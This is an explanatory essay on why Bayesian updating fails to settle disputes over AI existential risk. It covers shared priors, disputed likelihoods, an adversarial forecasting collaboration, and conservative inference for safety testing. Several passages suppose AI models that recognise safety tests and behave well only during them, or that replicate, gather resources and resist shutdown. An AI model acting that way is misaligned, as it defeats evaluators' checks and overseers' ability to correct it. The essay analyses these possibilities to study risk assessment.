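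Suppose the worried reader, who starts at 5%, and the doubtful reader, who starts at 0.1%, both see a long series of independent observations, each either a warning or a reassurance. They agree that two thirds will be warnings if the claim is true and one third if it is false, so each warning doubles their odds and each reassurance halves them.

If the claim is true, about 20 of the first 30 observations will be warnings. That multiplies the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which takes the worried reader to 98% and the doubtful reader to 51%. After 60 observations with 40 warnings, both readers are above 99.9%, so their priors no longer matter for most purposes.

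David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a textbook version. Two people watch the same data, and before they start they agree on which events have a probability of zero. Let P and Q be their probabilities after the data so far, and let the distance between them be the largest value of

|P(D) − Q(D)|

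for any future event D. As the data accumulate, this distance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, distinguish this strong form of merging from a weaker one, in which people need only agree about the next observation.

Agreeing on what is possible is a weak requirement. Estimates of 5% and 0.1% meet it, but an estimate of exactly zero does not, and no amount of evidence would move a person who held it.

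People who agree on what is possible can also reach the same wrong conclusion. In an example from Liang's notes, a signal appears two thirds of the time, but the observer considers only rates of 80% and 50%. After a thousand observations at the true rate, the evidence favours 80% over 50% by about 2,700 to 1. Everyone who began with those two possibilities will agree on 80%, even though the true rate is two thirds.

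The theorem gives no bound on how long agreement will take, and it covers only predictions of future observations. Two people can predict the same observations and still disagree about what explains them.

The theorem can fail to apply to disputes over AI risk for four reasons. The two sides may have no past cases that both accept as relevant. They may share results but disagree about how probable those results were. They may be estimating different outcomes under the same name. Or the data that would settle the question may arrive too late to be useful. Identifying the reason matters because more tests won't resolve a dispute between two people who mean different things by "catastrophe".

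### Disputed likelihoods

Suppose two people agree on a prior of 10% that a new model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes a certain safety test 99% of the time. One of them thinks a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time, because it would recognise the test and behave well. The other thinks the test is hard to cheat and that a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time.

The model passes. The first person multiplies the odds of 1:9 by 0.90/0.99, and the second multiplies them by 0.20/0.99. If the model takes the test again and both people treat the results as independent, each multiplies by their own ratio again after every pass.

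| Passes | Dangerous models pass 90% of the time | Dangerous models pass 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 0.45% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 0.004% |

They began with the same prior and saw the same results, yet their estimates now differ by a factor of about 1,700. If a regulator allowed the release of any model whose probability of being dangerous was below 0.1%, the second person would approve this one after three passes, while the first would want fifty. The disagreement may sound less serious in percentage points, because that gap has stayed at around 7.

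Treating the passes as independent is optimistic about how much repeated testing can show. If a model that wrongly passes once will pass every time, repeating the test adds no information, and the first person's estimate stays at 9.2% however often the model passes. A single failure would be much more informative than a pass, raising the two people's estimates to 53% and 90% and alarming both.

The disputed number is hard to measure because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous. Testers could build some by planting a dangerous flaw in models. If five such models all passed, the evidence would favour the 90% figure over the 20% figure by about 1,800 to 1. The second person could still reply that a planted flaw may be easier or harder to hide than one that arises by itself. Agreeing on the 10% would settle only the easier part of this dispute.

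### Learning without agreeing

Both people in that example were certain of their pass rates. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that less dogmatic people can also fail to learn from the results how informative the test is, even with unlimited data.

In their main example, with numbers added here for illustration, two people share a 10% prior that a model is dangerous. They will see an endless series of public signals, some of which are warnings. The first person is 99% sure that the share of warnings will be within 2.5 percentage points of 70% if the model is dangerous, and within 2.5 points of 30% if it is safe. The second is 99% sure of the same ranges around 80% if it is dangerous and 20% if it is safe. Each reserves the remaining 1% for the possibility that the signals have no known connection with danger, in which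 case all shares of warnings are equally likely.

The share turns out to be 70%. For the first person, the probability density at that share is 19.81 if the model is dangerous (0.99/0.05 + 0.01) and 0.01 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 1,981, which raises the 10% prior to 99.5%. The second person expected 80% or 20%, so a share of 70% falls in the 1% set aside for meaningless signals, and this person's estimate stays at 10%.

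Before the first signal arrived, each was about 99% sure they would eventually learn the truth. Each could also see that any share of warnings that convinced one of them would look meaningless to the other, so both could already predict lasting disagreement.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because both people now predict that 70% of future signals will be warnings. But as Liang explains, a dangerous model and a safe model that both produce 70% warnings generate the same data, so no further signals can separate them. Statisticians call such a state "not identified."

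Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model of learning has some version of this problem. However small the permitted uncertainty about the signals, some form of it leaves a substantial disagreement, though not every form does. In a standard family of cases, the outcome depends on how quickly a person's confidence falls as rates get further from the one they expect. Disagreement can last if confidence falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but disappears if it falls as fast as in a normal distribution. When the uncertainty is small, people's estimates also stay close together for a long intermediate period before finer details of the data drive them apart. Several years of growing agreement about AI would therefore not guarantee that the agreement will last.

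Acemoglu and colleagues argue that people may be unsure which way a signal points, as well as how strongly. In their example, inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

The same could happen with safety tests. If a safe model passes each test 99% of the time, it should fail about ten in a thousand, and its chance of passing them all is 0.004%. A perfect record would therefore suggest that the tests are easier than people thought or that the model recognises them. One person might find the record reassuring and another might find it worrying, and neither would be making an obvious mistake.

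### Storms that nobody recorded

The same difficulty appears in ordinary science, where nobody suspects that the data are meant to deceive. The statistician Jay Kadane and his colleagues asked whether hurricanes in the North Atlantic had become more frequent over the past 150 years. Gelman (2026) published Kadane's account in *A consensus–but it's a consensus of uncertainty*.

The team used HURDAT, the standard hurricane database, which lists a storm only if at least two independent measurements put its wind speed above a threshold. In the early years, people recorded a hurricane only if they observed it from a ship or it reached land. By the end of the period, satellites detected every hurricane. The team therefore had to model how the chance of detecting a storm changed over time.

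Suppose the database lists five hurricanes a year in the early period and ten a year in the satellite era. If early observers recorded half of all hurricanes, the true number was ten a year and hasn't changed. If they recorded 40%, it was 12.5 and hurricanes have become rarer, but if they recorded 70%, it was about seven and hurricanes have become more common. We can't tell from the database which is right, because it omits the hurricanes nobody saw.

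Kadane's team found that seemingly harmless changes to the prior on one parameter could make the frequency rise, stay constant or fall. They concluded that they did not know the answer, and they expect nobody ever will.

Kadane offered the study as an objection to Gelman and Hennig, who had listed consensus among the virtues of good statistical work. He thinks pressure to reach a consensus would have been counterproductive, because the study's finding was that there was none. Gelman replied that the right consensus about the hurricanes is that we don't know, and that scientific consensus can include uncertainty. He compared the case to the 2024 American presidential election, when reasonable forecasters agreed that the result was highly uncertain and some people mistook a 50% forecast for giving up.

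The election is not a close parallel, because forecasters there reached similar probabilities from different models, while the hurricane team found opposite trends despite starting from similar priors. In the comments under the post, Kadane added that when two analyses disagree, reporting only that "we" don't know can hide a real difference of opinion. He would prefer each person to state their own conclusion and the reasons for it, and he sees virtue in that even when people never agree.

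Hennig, who also joined the discussion, defended consensus as a major aim of science because people have no direct access to the truth, and the agreement of knowledgeable critics is one of the few checks they have. He meant agreement that people reach through free exchange and that survives criticism, and he rejected any pressure to agree.

Kadane's argument is stronger when applied to AI risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 0.1% would support different laws, so "we don't know" is a poor summary of their dispute. It is a fair summary of the hurricane record because the team had no stake in any of the three trends. Gelman's wording is still useful for AI risk, since the two people might agree that the evidence so far isn't enough to show whose estimate is better. They could then record both estimates without either having to pretend to be undecided.

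### Eight weeks of argument

Months of debate changed few minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and some readers suspected that the participants had never properly engaged with one another's arguments. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents had to represent each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

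The project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with a member of the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read the case for concern in advance, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists.

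All of them estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but little of that change came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public, as OpenAI had just released GPT-4. Only one cited something like learning a base rate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered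 them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose while their mean fell, so it is doubtful that they moved towards the other group at all.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a final survey, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and the sceptics and the concerned participants each described the other group's position largely as that group did. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, and they accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. The small groups were also chosen for disagreeing strongly, so people with less settled views might have moved further.

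### What an answer is worth

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. Ideally, these questions could be answered by 2030. The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in greater depth.

For each question, a participant gave the probability of a yes, written P(C), and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, using the rule

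P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

where U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

The first measure, the value of information, is how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change their estimate. It weights each possible change by its probability, so a question about a shocking but very unlikely event may have little value. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a yes at 20%. A yes would lower the risk estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. They compare each question's value with that of the most informative answer possible, from an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half the participants in each group, some question had at least 5–10% of the value of the oracle's answer.

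These percentages can be checked with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which for a probability p is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

An oracle would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty to zero. The question in the example reduces it by 5% on average. In a matching example, a sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41% depending on the answer, which reduces the sceptic's uncertainty by 9% on average.

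The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much a question's answer should change the gap between two people's estimates. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents on this measure, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

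The rules of probability make it hard for new evidence to narrow a disagreement much on average. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that testers will find a dangerous capability. If testers find it, the estimates rise to 30% and 0.4%. If not, they fall to 17.5% and 0.025%. The gap will be either 29.6 or about 17.5 points, and the weighted average of these is 19.9, the same as the current gap. This happens whenever both people give the finding the same probability and the more worried person's estimate stays higher either way, because each person's possible estimates, weighted by their probability, must average out to the current one.

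A crux can therefore narrow the expected gap only if the two people disagree about how likely the finding is, or if the finding could change which of them has the higher estimate. Suppose the worried person gives the finding a 50% chance and would move to a risk estimate of 25% if it occurs and 15% if it doesn't. The doubtful person gives it a 5% chance and would move to 1.05% or 0.05%. By the doubtful person's probabilities, the expected gap falls from 19.9 percentage points to 15.4. By the worried person's, it falls only to 19.5. The Forecasting Research Institute says in its summary that it is exploring a related measure of how far one side should expect to move if the other side is right about the chances of a crux.

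The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities, which takes up much of the public debate, was a weak crux for both groups.

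Disputed likelihoods were a problem here too. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that two people asked to suppose that an AI system has resisted being shut down may imagine different events. Someone who already expects dangerous AI may think of a system that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may think of a harmless incident that meets the wording of the question. If so, learning in 2030 that the answer was yes would be less informative than either expects, because they would then argue about what kind of incident had occurred.

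### No common cases

Some of the disagreement came from assumptions that participants held before considering any evidence about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did to large mammals on most continents.

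This dispute is an example of the reference class problem, and collecting more cases would not resolve it. A better count of extinct mammoths would not persuade a sceptic who thinks mammoths are irrelevant. Someone who expects the danger to begin when AI becomes much more capable than people would likewise not be reassured by another decade of gradual change.

The two groups used the same form of argument to reach opposite conclusions. Sceptics said that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong, while a concerned participant said that survival requires many things to go right. If extinction takes six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 1.6%. If survival instead depends on six independent safeguards, each with a 90% chance of holding, the probability that at least one fails is 47%. Both calculations are correct, but the result depends on whether one treats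 catastrophe or safety as the outcome that needs explaining.

The groups also disagreed about what counts as a reason. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. A shared prior can't settle this disagreement, since two people might both start at 1% and still disagree about whether such an argument should change that estimate at all.

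### One name for several outcomes

People can also appear to disagree because they are estimating different events. The collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. A disaster that killed seven billion people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt.

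When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% for the concerned participants and 1% for the sceptics. The medians still differ by a factor of about 32, compared with about 170 for the groups' final estimates of existential catastrophe. Several sceptics had stressed how hard it would be to kill everybody, and this argument is much weaker when the question allows for survivors.

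A reader who commented on the institute's summary had the opposite concern. The reader's estimates for very bad outcomes were similar to the concerned group's, but the reader thought human extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The reader therefore found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a broader set of outcomes over a longer period. They asked for the probability that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or push human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The medians were 40% for the concerned participants and 30% for the sceptics. The groups also gave similar medians, 88% and 90%, for the probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

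The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed most about timing. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Both sides put the risk over a thousand years at 30% or more, but the question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so the answers don't show how much each change contributed to the agreement. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which is about nineteen times their estimate for existential catastrophe by then. Either they expect the danger to come mainly later, or much of their 30% is for misery or a halved population. An author who wrote "both sides agree that the risk is at least 30%" would be using a number that neither side meant as an estimate of extinction this century.

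### Which premises the two sides dispute

The collaboration took months of skilled people's time. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead looked for the sources of disagreement in existing public statements. They collected what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, then used several language models to break each argument into five kinds of premises: facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

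For existential risk, the study compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. It used models to look for pairs of premises that could not both be true, and to separate root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root was resolved.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
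| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Optimists and pessimists spend much of their time discussing facts but disagree about them comparatively rarely. They disagree more about what causes what and what will happen. Definitions account for the small remainder of their disagreements.

The study's example is two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually, so that safety measures can keep pace and well-behaved AI systems can contain harmful ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he thinks a failure on this scale would leave no second chance.

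Causal disagreements are often disputes over likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If LeCun is right about how AI develops, a safe world would be expected to have a decade of small, contained accidents. On Yampolskiy's view, the same decade would also precede a disaster. A common prior would not change how either man interprets those accidents.

Koçak and colleagues argue that the kind of disagreement determines what might resolve it. Research and critical tests can narrow causal disputes, and people can revise forecasts as evidence comes in. Disputes over definitions and values call for translation or negotiation. The team found more signs of these disputes in the debate about AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a real relationship, but the sample for that debate was too small for a firm conclusion.

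Some disagreements do not fit neatly into the study's categories. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether the historical pattern of new technologies and countermeasures applies to risks from which nobody can recover. The study classes this disagreement as factual, but more facts would not settle it, because the question is which past cases resemble AI. Some of the 19% may therefore be disputes about reference classes. The sample also comes from one podcast. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they assessed only how the models extracted the premises, not how the models sorted the disagreements.

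Koçak and colleagues note that the collaboration also found differences in forecasts and causal models rather than moral differences. The finding is more credible because two very different methods reached it. It is also fairly hopeful, since people who want the same outcome have a reason to look for evidence together.

### Data that arrive too late

Two people who agree on the relevant cases, the likelihoods and the outcome may still have to act before the decisive observations are available. Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers by 2030, but the catastrophe could happen at any time before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that events before 2030 may reveal too little about the rest of the century.

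Low estimates are also slow to move. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen, included in Liang's notes, shows that under certain conditions, two people who agree on what a signal means each expect more information to bring the other closer to their own view. But the expected movement can be tiny. With the laboratory test from the first example of Bayes' rule, which had 60% and 20% chances of a worrying result, the doubtful reader would go from 0.1% to 0.3% after a worrying result and to 0.05% otherwise. The worried reader, at 5%, gives the worrying result a 22% chance, and so expects the doubtful reader to end up at 0.105% on average.

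The answers in 2030 will at least show which group forecast the near future better. The institute leaves open how much that should affect trust in the group's estimates for 2100. The groups may also turn out to be about equally accurate, since experts and superforecasters in the earlier tournament often agreed about short-term progress in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

Waiting for evidence is also riskier on the concerned group's timeline than on the sceptics'. The sceptics mostly said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. Waiting for them is sensible for people who expect humans to remain in charge until about 2450, but the concerned group's median date was 2045. If they are right, a demonstration that convinced everybody in 2040 would leave five years to respond.

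## Arguing without a single agreed prior

When a government has to act before decisive data arrive, its advisers may never agree on a prior. They can still argue usefully if they agree on something smaller, such as which priors are reasonable, how strongly the evidence supports each view, or what a precaution would cost. The less they agree on, the weaker their conclusion will be, but a weak conclusion is sometimes enough to decide what to do.

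### Updating a whole set of priors

One approach is to take every prior that a reasonable observer might hold, update each on the same evidence, and report the lowest and highest results. For a claim that is either true or false, it is enough to update the lowest and highest priors, because a higher prior always leads to a higher posterior.

Freitas-Groff's comparison with past cases gave priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. If everyone accepted evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the lowest prior would rise from odds of 1:9,999 to 5:9,999, a probability of 0.05%. The highest would rise from 1:5 to 5:5, or 50%.

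Every estimate has gone up, but the range has grown from about 17 percentage points to 50. A ministry that would act at 10% still can't tell whether to act. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,100 to raise even the lowest prior to 10%. To bring the highest prior below 1%, it would have to be about 20 times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true.

Plenty of test data would narrow the range, just as it brings a sceptic's and an enthusiast's estimates of a capability closer together. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies sets of priors to tests of language models. It defines a model's reliability as the probability that the model completes a given number of future tasks without failing, under a stated pattern of use, so a programmer and a lawyer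 can get different ranges for the same model. The method assumes that the model starts each task with no memory of the last one. It therefore doesn't apply to AI agents that work through long projects, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows, and much of the concern about catastrophe is about such agents.

Someone also has to decide which priors are reasonable. The easiest way to please everyone is to admit every prior anyone proposes, but adding a prior can't narrow the range and may widen it. If a doubtful adviser insists on a prior of one in a billion and a worried one insists on 90%, a likelihood ratio of 5 produces a range from 0.0000005% to 98%. Excluding a prior requires an argument that its holder might reject, which is the difficulty the method was supposed to avoid.

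A fair rule is to admit a prior only if its holder can give grounds for it, such as a reference class, a model or a panel's judgement. People will still dispute the grounds, but they can ignore many of these disputes. For example, lowering the top of Freitas-Groff's range of priors from 1 in 6 to 1 in 8 would reduce the highest posterior from 50% to 42%, which would change few decisions.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

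An author can also start from the conclusion and calculate the prior it needs. Statisticians call this reverse-Bayes analysis, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1950. The break-even prior in the first section's example came from the same calculation. The author divides the odds of the conclusion by the likelihood ratio:

required prior odds = odds of the conclusion / likelihood ratio

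If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, a reader needs a prior of at least about 2.2% (odds of 1:45) to conclude that a risk is at least 10% (odds of 1:9). The table gives the prior needed for other conclusions.

| Likelihood ratio | To reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.55% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |

The calculation also works on estimates that people have already announced. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median estimate for an existential catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Suppose both groups had agreed that the evidence about modern AI systems has a combined likelihood ratio of 5. The sceptics' prior would then have been 0.024% and the concerned group's 4.8%. Both priors fall within Freitas-Groff's range, so neither group could use that range to show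 that the other's prior was unreasonable.

Reverse-Bayes analysis shows which prior a conclusion requires, but not whether that prior is right. A reader who dislikes the conclusion can just say that 2.2% is too high. The method is also limited by people's difficulty in telling small probabilities apart.

### Leaving the prior to the reader

Forensic scientists often report only a likelihood ratio. Suppose a DNA profile from a crime scene matches a suspect, and one unrelated person in a million has that profile. The scientist tells the court that the match is a million times more probable if the suspect left the sample than if an unrelated person did. The court has heard the rest of the evidence, so it supplies the prior.

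The prior can greatly change the conclusion even with evidence this strong. If any of 5 million people could have left the sample, the match gives a probability of only 17% that the suspect did. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to 100 people, the probability is 99.99%. A scientist who announced either figure would be judging the other evidence, which is the court's job.

This division of labour works for DNA because laboratories have databases that show how common each profile is. Nobody has a database of dangerous AI models, so two experts can disagree about how often such a model would pass a safety test and therefore report different likelihood ratios.

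Another, less obvious problem is that a likelihood ratio can contain a prior. In 1998 Emily Rosa published a test of practitioners who claimed to feel an energy field around the human body. Without being able to see, they had to say which of their hands hers was near, and they were right 70 times out of 150. Guessing implies a 50% success rate, but the hypothesis that they could feel something doesn't specify a rate, so calculating the likelihood ratio requires a prior over possible rates. If we assume a rate of exactly 55%, the result favours guessing by 5.8 to 1. If we assume every rate from 50% to 100% is equally likely, it favours guessing by 17 to 1.

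"This model is dangerous" is just as imprecise. It covers models that recognise a safety test and behave well during it, and models that don't recognise it. With the pass rates used earlier (90% for the first kind, 20% for the second and 99% for safe models), the chance that a dangerous model passes depends on how common each kind is. If the two kinds are equally common, the chance is 55% and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.56. The equal shares are a prior, and a reader who sees only the 0.56 can't separate it out. Publishing a ratio for each kind, 0.91 for models that recognise the test and 0.20 for those that don't, is better because readers can then choose their own weights.

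### Agreeing on one statement about the prior

Engineers who assess the software in nuclear power stations or autonomous vehicles have a similar problem. Good systems rarely fail, so testing produces few or no failures, and the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that an assessor who has to state a complete prior will add assumptions that nobody can justify, perhaps only because a curve is mathematically convenient.

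Conservative Bayesian inference requires the parties to agree on only one partial statement about the prior, such as "We are 90% confident that this system meets its safety target," rather than a full prior. The analyst then considers every prior consistent with that statement, updates each one on the test record, and reports the lowest resulting confidence in the safety claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to develop this approach.

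Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to deaths per mile. Let ε be the developers' target for this rate, θ the agreed confidence that the vehicle meets the target, and p the less demanding rate that the developers want to claim. After n miles without a death, the lowest confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is

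θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

This is Bayes' rule applied to the least favourable prior. That prior makes a good vehicle only just good enough, with a rate of exactly ε, so that it gets as little credit as possible for a clean record. It makes a bad vehicle only just too dangerous, with a rate barely above p, so that a clean record counts against it as little as possible. In odds form, the result is

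θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]^n

The first factor is the prior odds, which the parties have agreed on. The second is the smallest likelihood ratio that any prior in the set allows.

American drivers have about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Suppose developers aim for a vehicle a hundred times safer, but only want to claim with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If everyone agrees on a prior confidence of 90% that the vehicle meets the hundredfold target, it must drive 69 million miles without a death to support the claim. At 50% it needs 273 million, and at 10% it needs 476 million. A standard RAND Corporation analysis, which uses no prior, requires 275 million, about the same as the 50% prior.

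Doubtful and worried people could both use this result. Someone who grants a prior probability of only 10% instead of 90% demands about seven times as much driving, even though the prior odds differ by a factor of 81. The two groups also don't have to agree on the shape of the prior or on how bad a bad vehicle might be.

However, a partial statement of a prior gives weaker support than a full prior would. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares the two for software that acts only on demand. With a flat prior over all failure rates, the software must handle 4,602 demands without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. Suppose the assessor instead keeps only three probabilities from that flat prior, for failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million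 and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. If the rest of the prior is left open, the software must handle 46,861 demands without failure, about ten times as many.

### What conservative inference can't do

No amount of safe driving can support a claim stronger than the original target. If the parties agree only on a 90% chance that the rate is below ε, some of the priors they allow give zero probability to rates much lower than ε, and testing can't change that.

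To allow for failures, Zhao, Robu and colleagues add the assumption that no vehicle can do better than one death in 10^15 miles. With the 90% prior, their theorem implies that one death would raise the required mileage from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because, under the least favourable prior, a good vehicle almost never kills anybody, so even one death is very strong evidence that the vehicle is bad.

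More detailed records can make this worse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides when to intervene in a vehicle's driving. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor assumes only that the total failure rate can't be below some tiny value. If the log records a failure but not its type, the assessor's confidence can recover after the monitor works well for long enough. If the log also records the type, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and never recovers, because the assumption allows a prior under which a good monitor would almost never fail that way. An assessor who ignores the type and calls the result conservative may therefore be too optimistic. The remedy is to agree on a minimum rate for each type of failure.

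The reported confidence is also conservative for only one claim. A different claim generally has a different worst-case prior, so a single observer might not be able to consistently believe both worst-case results.

Developers often change AI systems, which makes old test records less relevant. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a simpler case, in which the same vehicle moves from winter to summer driving. The parties add a second statement, that they are 90% confident summer is no more dangerous than winter. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are then worth about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence reportedly raises the worst-case confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Both percentages seem too high. With the summer scenarios alone, a prior that puts 80% on a failure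 rate of 1 in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000 meets every stated condition but gives only 82.7%, not 84.4%. Even so, people can reuse part of an old record without assuming that nothing has changed.

### Where the agreed statement could come from

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound. This is a base rate, so it raises the usual disputes about which systems are similar. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, starts instead from the confidence that a program has no faults at all. Because a program without faults never fails, the chance that the program survives any number of future uses is at least as high as that confidence. This approach suits small programs that engineers can check line by line, but not language models, which are known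 to make mistakes.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how hard it would be to justify a high prior confidence for an advanced AI system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper examines a small fragment of one, which argued that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, and 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. If confidence in each part were 90%, multiplying the seven figures would give 48% confidence in the whole. Adding up the seven 10% doubts instead, which doesn't assume that they are independent, would leave only 30%. Barrett and colleagues add that several separate arguments for the same claim might give higher confidence.

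Conservative inference is still useful when the parties' prior confidence is low, since testers can compensate with more tests. For example, suppose the parties agree on a 10% chance that an AI system makes a certain kind of serious error in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. They would then need about 57,000 tasks without such an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. If they agreed on a 50% chance, they would need about 33,000.

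Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent and resemble real use. A system that recognises tests and behaves better in them breaks that assumption, whatever prior the parties choose. The method doesn't work for extinction either, because testers can't count thousands of independent occasions on which it could have happened but didn't. Conservative inference could help people agree about how reliable a safeguard is, but that is only one part of a risk estimate.

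### When the disagreement does not affect the decision

Sometimes people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability P. Its expected benefit is P × L, so it is worth taking if

P > C / L

For a loss of $10 trillion, a measure that costs $5 billion has a threshold of 0.05%. The sceptics at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20% should both support it. A measure that costs $500 billion has a threshold of 5%, so the concerned group should support it and the sceptics should oppose it. A measure that costs $3 trillion has a threshold of 30%, so both groups should oppose it. Their disagreement matters only for measures with a threshold between 0.12% and 20%.

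Thresholds also make a probability easier to interpret. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Whether 15% is high depends on the proposed response. It is three times the threshold for the $500 billion measure and half the threshold for the $3 trillion one.

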